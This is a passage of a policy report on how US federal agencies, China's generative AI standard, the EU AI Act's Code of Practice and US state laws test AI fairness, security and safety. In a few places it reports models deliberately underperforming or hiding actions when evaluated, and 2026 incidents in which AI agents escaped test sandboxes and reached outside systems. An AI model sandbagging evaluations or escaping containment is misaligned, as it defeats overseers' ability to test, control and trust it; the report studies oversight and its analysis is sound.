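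Agencies' published inventories of their AI uses show a modest shift. Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%. Part of the fall in the percentage comes from NASA, which went from 18 reported uses to 425 because it started including more research. Only one of the 425 was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 13.9%.

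Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight others gained the label. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. So most of the riskier systems stayed covered, and most of the others dropped out because of the threshold, which OMB could have narrowed without merging the two categories.

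### What agencies had done by the deadlines

The deadline under M-24-10 was 1 December 2024, but agencies could ask OMB for up to one extra year for a particular use. According to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in an early version of that year's inventory received an extension. Independent evaluation was among the most common practices that agencies said they needed more time for. An agency with an extension might still have done some testing, since it could have been missing only one practice. But OMB replaced the rules four months after the deadline, so the full requirements probably never took effect for most of these uses.

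M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply and does not provide for extensions. It exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. It also keeps the old waivers, which let the chief AI officer drop a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

Around the deadline, the technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and their answers varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, filled in all the risk management fields for the 90 it had deployed and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent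 review. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Copilot tools at a national laboratory, which freed them from the requirements. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 169 high-impact uses, hadn't published updates.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one case, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department didn't classify the tool as high-impact. Waivers may become more common at Homeland Security, where a newer policy allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a ban on a particular use, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

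### What the inventories say about testing

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that testing before deployment was established for 45 of them and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

These figures may make the agencies look worse than they are. Agencies have to answer the risk questions only for deployed uses, and the 445 include systems that are still in development or have been retired. The file may also lack some April updates. But Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

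For each of the eight safeguards that AI Analytics tracks, agencies left either 317 or 318 uses unanswered, which suggests that they usually skipped the whole group of questions. If they had attended to the easy properties and neglected the hard ones, the number of blanks should have varied more between safeguards. Among the uses with answers, agencies reported an established appeal process least often, for 16 uses, compared with 37 for a fail-safe. They marked appeals as not applicable for another 34 uses.

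Better answers from agencies wouldn't settle the matter, because they aren't asked for test results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine risk management fields for deployed high-impact uses, and most are multiple choice. Agencies report in one field whether they have conducted testing before deployment, and in another whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe, but none of the nine is for test results. An agency could give the same answer for a gas valve controller that has survived 30,000 simulated surges and one that has survived three.

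The agencies' answers also reveal little about fairness. In the one field about demographic groups, they list the demographic variables that the model uses as inputs. Suppose the CV screener selects 30% of men and 24% of women but never receives an applicant's sex as an input. The agency could truthfully leave sex out of its answer, and readers wouldn't learn about the gap. In both cases OMB collects evidence that a process exists, much as we would expect from the argument about auditing. However, agencies may have detailed test results that they don't publish. Friedler, who noticed that the VA had described its precautions more fully in 2024, said the VA might still be taking the same ones.

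### Other explanations

OMB merged the two categories under a new president who wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. M-25-21 instructs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". That instruction probably changed their testing at least somewhat, whatever OMB called the categories.

Agencies also had fewer people to do the work. Brookings reports that staff cuts in early 2025 may have driven out AI specialists hired less than a year before, since recent recruits are easier to dismiss. In the multitask model, when a team shrinks, time spent on one test leaves less for the others, and this would happen whether there were two risk categories or one. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 and a partial one in 2026 probably made the work harder.

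Agencies' records were also incomplete long before the merger. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that only five had provided comprehensive information. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO (2026) later found that OMB's guidance didn't fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. Privacy is separate from fairness, security and safety, but the finding suggests that guidance can have gaps for reasons unrelated to how many categories it uses.

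An agency that kept its old tests would provide a better comparison. M-25-21 encourages agencies to develop their own practices, so the VA, for instance, could still compare error rates between groups of patients and list the ways a diagnostic tool might fail. If it published the error rates and the list, researchers could compare its testing with that of a similar agency that did only what OMB now requires.

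## China's generative AI standard: one assessment with fixed pass rates

China sets a numerical pass rate for chatbots, while the EU and the US federal government use words such as "appropriate". A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is expected to show that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a set of test questions are acceptable. The questions cover subjects as different as subversion and bad medical advice. Because the pass rate is fixed, we can work out how much each kind of failure counts.

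### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The current standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" in the English version it published of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

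*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that *anquan* also covers "content security", which includes control over sensitive political topics. A Chinese "safety assessment" can therefore consist largely of checking a chatbot's answers about politics. Chinese already had an everyday word that groups safety, security and censorship, whereas EU officials needed a new label to group their requirements. The drafters then added discrimination to the list of *anquan* risks, which brought in part of fairness.

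### From interim measures to a national standard

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document supplied a clear standard for the assessment. Providers assess their own service or hire an outside agency, and submit the report when they register the service with the authorities. If a provider does its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report.

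The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers. The "GB/T" prefix means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but China Briefing (2026) explains that regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding laws. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, so China already has practical experience that the EU lacks.

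In TC260-003, the committee told providers to watch for long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to uses such as writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. GB/T 45654 has no equivalent passage. Dropping it matters less than it might seem, because the passage was in chapter 4 and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so providers could already pass without testing for any of these things.

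### The questions and the pass rates

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each type in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

| Group | Examples | Types of risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and other prohibited content | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 8 | 400 |
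| Discrimination | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Infringement of others' rights | Danger to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Reliability in sensitive uses | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 2 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the other 870 questions. It must update the bank at least once a month.

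The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the chatbot's answers. The assessor also uses technical tools, such as keyword searches and classification models, to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in each check must be acceptable.

A chatbot could do well on this test by refusing to answer anything remotely sensitive. To prevent that, the provider builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the chatbot should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The first bank has to cover only the political and discrimination groups, so the chatbot is tested on those two groups twice. The second includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and customs, and about gender and health. In samples of at least 300 questions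 from each bank, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and at most 5% of those from the second.

Only the 90% pass rate is in the main text of GB/T 45654. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so a provider has some room to argue for a different method.

Other parts of the assessment are judged separately, so a high score on the question bank doesn't excuse a provider that never looked for backdoors. A provider can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and a manual check of at least 4,000 items must find at least 96% of them clean. For security, the provider has to look for backdoors, audit its code and monitor what users type for attacks. However, the assessor mostly checks these duties by reading policies and records, and the model doesn't have to withstand an attack.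 Services for critical infrastructure or medicine need protective measures suited to the risk, and the assessor likewise checks that the technical plans include them.

### A medical chatbot that passes

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that gives the public medical advice. The company thinks officials care most about politics, so it writes the minimum number of questions for every other group and puts all 870 extra questions in the political group. The figures below are invented, and they assume the sample has exactly the same proportions as the question bank.

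| Group | Questions in the sample | Unacceptable answers | Failure rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and other prohibited content | 635 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Discrimination | 225 | 18 | 8% |
| Commercial violations | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Infringement of others' rights | 70 | 22 | 31% |
| Reliability in sensitive uses | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **86** | **8.6%** |

The chatbot passes with 91.4% acceptable answers. If the technical check gives the same result, and the chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse and only 9 of the 300 it should answer, it passes the whole output test. Yet it got 16 of the 20 reliability questions wrong, and reliability matters most in a medical service. If it had failed all 20, the total would still have been 91%.

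The company's choice of questions largely determines these weights. In a bank of 2,000, reliability can make up anything from 2% to 45.5% of the questions, and political content anything from 20% to 63.5%. The minimum shares are lower in a larger bank because the minimums are fixed numbers of questions. A group's minimum share also depends on how many types the drafters divided it into. Discrimination by occupation and endangering someone's physical or mental health are each a single type, but the minimum is 50 questions for the first and 20 for the second.

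A rare but severe failure would almost never change the result. For example, the chatbot might tell a family with headaches and a faulty boiler to sleep it off when they have carbon monoxide poisoning. That answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, the same as an insulting remark about plumbers, and would make the chatbot fail only if there were already 100 other unacceptable answers. The assessor would also probably miss it. If the chatbot gives an answer this dangerous once in 10,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in ten chance of including one. Ruling out such rare failures takes far larger samples.

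The test is also a poor measure of fairness, despite its 450 questions on discrimination. The assessor looks for discriminatory content in one answer at a time. If employers asked a chatbot to recommend job applicants and it chose 30% of men and 24% of women, each answer might look inoffensive. The gap would appear only if someone compared the groups, which the standard doesn't require. The standard thoroughly tests whether single answers contain prohibited content, which can be a matter of fairness, security or safety.

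### Extreme risks in the governance frameworks

TC260 also addresses catastrophic failure in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it released with China's computer emergency response centre in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, including terrorists learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and people losing control of advanced systems. The proposed remedies include removing sensitive material from training data and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

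However, the framework isn't binding, and it sets no tests for these remedies. A provider could install a circuit breaker without showing that it works. The framework does call for an AI safety assessment system, with later standards intended to fill in the details. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would.

Some of those standards are now being drafted. In July 2026, TC260 published a draft for grading AI applications by the probability and severity of harm. According to China Briefing, it has five levels, and an application's overall grade is the strictest level that applies. Under the 90% rule, by contrast, hundreds of good answers can outweigh a terrible one. But the draft only sorts applications, and a high grade doesn't yet trigger a particular test.

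A planned mandatory standard on AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, comes closer to a test of human control. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, it covers human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear and that binding rules might come too early. How well the standard tests human control will depend largely on whether providers have to demonstrate the shutdown or only describe it.

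Neither document is a standard specifically for catastrophic risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) still calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks, which suggests that the committee has none to enforce. It also reports that some models deliberately perform worse, or conceal what they have done, when they detect an evaluation. TC260 acknowledges that this threatens the validity of safety evaluations, and it is hard to see how a question bank with a 90% pass rate could solve this problem.

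Chinese researchers do test for extreme risks outside the standard. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in May 2026 that its own monitoring had found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assess five kinds of frontier risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to draft TC260-003 and whose director chairs TC260's new working group on AI. TC260 therefore has access to people who know how to run such tests, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why the standard contains none.

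Politics is a more likely explanation. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that discrimination has played a smaller part. A separate safety standard from the same government might well have left out extreme risks too. But the broad meaning of *anquan* does let a test made up mostly of questions about politics and discrimination count as a safety test.

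### The case for and against fixed pass rates

With a fixed pass rate, a company knows what it has to achieve, and an official has a simple reason to object if it falls short. Under the draft EU standard on risk management, by contrast, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Chinese test is also good at measuring common failures. With 1,000 questions and a score near 90%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so a chatbot that answers a fifth of the questions unacceptably has almost no chance of passing by luck. The limit on refusals is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, because without it a company could raise its score by making its chatbot refuse more questions.

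Companies write many of the questions to provoke bad answers, so a model that just meets the 90% pass rate should give harmful answers to far fewer than one in ten everyday questions.

The scores are less comparable than they seem because each provider can write its own questions. A score of 92% on hard questions may be better than 97% on easy ones. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but it doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model could learn to handle familiar questions without becoming safer on new ones. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones.

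A common benchmark would solve part of this. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have started to build one, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented facts. CSET also questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Under TC260-003, a report could also conclude that a service only "partially" met the requirements, if the provider explained why and what it planned to do.

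The standard's omissions matter more if companies do only what it requires. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that China's leading AI labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A lab with that attitude has little reason to look for failures that can't affect whether it passes. The finding doesn't prove that the standard caused the attitude, and several people Asia Society spoke to blamed American limits on computing power for undermining safety.

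Most of these faults come from pooling the risks, and TC260 could fix them while keeping fixed pass rates. It could require 90% within each group, but it would then need many more reliability questions, because 20 are too few to distinguish a chatbot that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. It could also fail any model that gives one of a few named answers, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever its total score. Loss of control would need a different kind of test, in which assessors give the model tools and a task and then try to shut it down.

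## Rules for catastrophic risk alone in the EU and US states

The EU AI Act groups fairness, security and safety in its rules for high-risk systems but has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties concerning systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from such models. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on catastrophic risk that leave fairness to other statutes. If merging the three properties weakens safety testing, these separate rules should produce better testing.

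### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

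Article 55 is short, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice with the details, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about systemic risk. Providers that sign it must always assess four risks:

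- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to cause attacks or accidents with such materials
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

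For each of these risks, the provider has to define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might cover models no more useful than a textbook, and the highest might cover models that can guide a novice through the whole process. The provider decides which safeguards each tier needs, and can release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

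Testing what a model can do partly avoids the statistical problem with rare failures. If a model can't design a pathogen even with expert help and the best available tools, nobody has to estimate how often it would. Once it can, the provider has to rely on safeguards, whose rare failures raise the same problem. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As with the gas valve, about 30,000 trials without a failure would be good evidence against a failure rate that high, but only for attacks like the ones in the test.

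The Code's requirements for the quality of evaluations are much more specific than those in Articles 9 to 15 for high-risk systems. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as people who might misuse the model would. They must reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly during a test, and must test its safeguards under attack. They must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a search for risks that the rules don't name. Public benchmarks cover some of the four risks thinly, so providers often need to build their own tests.

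Providers must also give evaluators enough staff, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. To meet the duty on responsibilities as the Code describes, a large company would put an executive who doesn't run research or product development in charge of monitoring systemic risk. The Code therefore encourages the separate teams and budgets that matter in the multitask model.

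Providers must normally also use qualified outside evaluators. They can skip this if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. By contrast, a company that makes a gas valve controller can assess its own system without outside evaluators.

Before releasing a model, the provider sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation invalid. It must also include the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Providers of the most capable models generally have to update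 the report every six months.

However, the Code leaves some of the hardest judgements to the provider. It sets no maximum probability of disaster, and a provider can give its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". The draft European standard for high-risk systems has the same weakness. The AI Office at least receives the provider's reasoning and can challenge it.

### Safety and security still share a chapter

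The Code separates catastrophic risk from most questions of fairness, but it combines safety with security. Each provider writes one framework for both and one report per model. Safety and security measures have separate commitments within those documents.

The Code is more concrete about security than about safety. Providers must set a security goal that covers threats from insiders and from outside attackers without state backing. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and checks on access rights at least every six months. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For safety, the Code requires "appropriate" measures and gives examples, such as filtering training data or limiting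 access to vetted users.

An auditor could check much of the security list without understanding how the model behaves. A chapter that combines safety and security could therefore still draw effort towards what is easier to check, which would now be part of security. The detailed rules on evaluations reduce this risk, because even a provider with excellent encryption must test for loss of control.

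Keeping safety and security together also makes sense here, because security measures can guard against the model itself. The Code counts AI models among the possible insider threats and calls for sandboxes, closed environments that keep a model from reaching other computers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both were safety failures because they resulted from the models' own behaviour, but better security around the tests might have prevented them.

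### The dispute over discrimination

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Early drafts of the Code put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every provider had to assess. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a second list of risks that providers could consider.

Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected that a voluntary code shouldn't narrow a law legislators had agreed. Civil society groups worried that companies would ignore risks to rights if assessing them was optional. A model used by millions could spread the same bias through many products, which is a reason to check for that bias before others build on the model.

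The argument for the shorter list relies on another part of the definition, which limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs of the drafting group called this limit the core of the definition. They were arguing that only about 5 to 15 companies should have these duties, but the same reading supports leaving discrimination off the mandatory list, because even a simple hiring tool can discriminate. Other laws also already prohibit discrimination. The Code's list takes account of international approaches to AI risk as well.

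The final Code is a compromise. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers still have to consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, while four categories need particular attention. When providers list possible risks, they have to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. CSET likewise distinguishes the four risks that providers must always assess from the others they are expected to identify.

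In practice, the provider decides whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk. The evaluation duties apply to discrimination only if the provider decides that it is. The provider must then run evaluations, but it may use something other than measurable tiers to judge the risk when tiers are unsuitable.

The critics have the stronger legal argument, since a definition that names fundamental rights can't exclude them altogether. The drafters have a reasonable point about which risks need a special regime for a few companies, but their division works only if somebody else tests for bias. If a company builds a CV screener on a general-purpose model, the high-risk rules require it to examine its data for bias, but only from December 2027. Discrimination law already applies, although it generally helps applicants only after they have reason to suspect a problem.

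The Commission has treated the duty as broader than the four risks. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate these providers' models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with yearly sales of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million.

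The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

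Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some hadn't published the required summary of their training data. This fits the idea that enforcement starts with what is easiest to check, because it is easy to see whether a company has published a summary. But copyright duties apply to many more providers than Article 55 does, and the Commission also asked about safety that week.

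In October the AI Office examined the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting on loss of control and whether people can still monitor new models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what had changed in the companies' safety practices.

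At the start of December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Act exempts research, and that lawyers doubt whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Companies that sign the Code also agree to assess risks during development, but the Code is voluntary and doesn't determine whether the Act itself covers that stage.

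Most publicly visible enforcement has therefore consisted of asking companies for information. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

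The EU's AI Office had fewer people working on AI safety than the chairs of the Code's drafting group had recommended. The chairs called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the AI Act. Agence Europe counted 40 of the Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 shortly before enforcement began.

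### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Discrimination doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it affects, so SB 53 separates the properties more completely than the EU does.

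California places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models, so California's law combines safety with security too. With each new frontier model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

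New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require such audits.

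| Rule | Applies from | Testing | Main documents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55, with the Code | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluations and adversarial tests required; the Code sets quality standards | Framework and model reports for the AI Office | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer describes its own approach | Public framework and model summaries | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
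| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Depends mainly on the developer's framework | Public framework | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Depends mainly on the developer's framework | Public framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Only the EU directly requires a developer to evaluate its model. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. A company could probably comply by promising very little in its framework, doing what it promised and describing the results honestly.

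SB 53 may discourage precise promises, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that commits to 30,000 simulated attacks before every release risks a fine if it runs 20,000. It would be harder to catch if it had committed only to "appropriate" testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

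The state laws have one advantage over the EU's approach in that outsiders can read the frameworks, so researchers and journalists can more easily compare companies' promises. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full documents, but companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What developers' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. The companies had published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before any of the three state laws took effect. The researchers scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

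Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

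The peer ceiling is highest for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, and lowest for risk analysis. This fits the prediction that companies find it easier to document procedures than to measure dangers. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. But the medians differ by only five percentage points, and the typical company was weak in every area. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although auditing is a well-established practice.

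Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They focused on known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

These results count against the view that merging fairness, security and safety is the main cause of thin safety assurance. The frameworks are about catastrophic risk, so fairness statistics weren't competing for space in them. Companies still said least about the failures that were hardest to foresee or measure.

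The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company might run tests it never promised, or ignore a promise that earned it points. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. A young industry would also probably do badly against standards from aviation. Even so, a regulator who has only the framework faces the same gaps.

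The frameworks also predate enforcement of the Code, which calls for several of the missing elements, including measurable tiers, open-ended testing and an independent executive for risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code goes beyond what companies had been doing. If signatories' later frameworks score much higher on these points, that would be good evidence that a dedicated rule can improve assurance, though the comparison would need to account for companies that would have improved anyway.

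### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the strongest outside scrutiny so far has come from voluntary agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

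OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

An evaluator inside a company can learn things a model report might not reveal, such as which tests the company decided not to run. No statute required either company to give evaluators this much access. The Code calls for outside evaluations and adequate access to the model, but not for outsiders to work almost as employees.

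The separate rules may still have had some influence. In August, the AI Office had asked developers about access for outside evaluators, and the two companies were answering questions about their summer incidents when they made these announcements. They also had reasons to reassure customers and the public. The timing alone is not enough to separate these causes.

A company can end voluntary access or narrow its scope when the findings become inconvenient. Illinois's audits will be harder to avoid, but they may examine less. If auditors mainly compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. The audits could add real assurance about the model if auditors can run their own tests or inspect the company's raw results.

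### What separation can leave out

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change has a reasonable defence. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. If the institute's staff don't have to produce fairness statistics, they have more time to study dangers that other organisations can't. Universities and companies can test for bias without access to classified information.

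But an institute that tests new models for weapons risks already has the access, computing power and staff to test them for bias as well. In the multitask model, k is negative here, which means that doing one task reduces the work needed for the other. Some of that saving is lost if another organisation tests for bias, because it has to arrange its own access, perhaps after the model is already on sale.

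The new name also makes it easier to overlook safety failures that involve no attacker, even though an institute with "security" in its title can still study them. The EU's Code includes loss of control among its four risks partly because a model might cause harm without anyone misusing it.

The change reduced testing for bias, but Britain's laws against discrimination still applied. The government could have limited the reduction by keeping a separate bias team, with its own budget, at the institute. Both teams could then have used the same access to the models without competing for staff time.

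## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only fairness, just as the state laws on frontier models cover only catastrophic risk. It applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and it doesn't require safety or security testing. Test teams therefore don't have to divide their time between fairness and other properties to comply with this law. If they still test only what is easiest to count, the reason can't be that the law puts fairness in the same category as safety and security.

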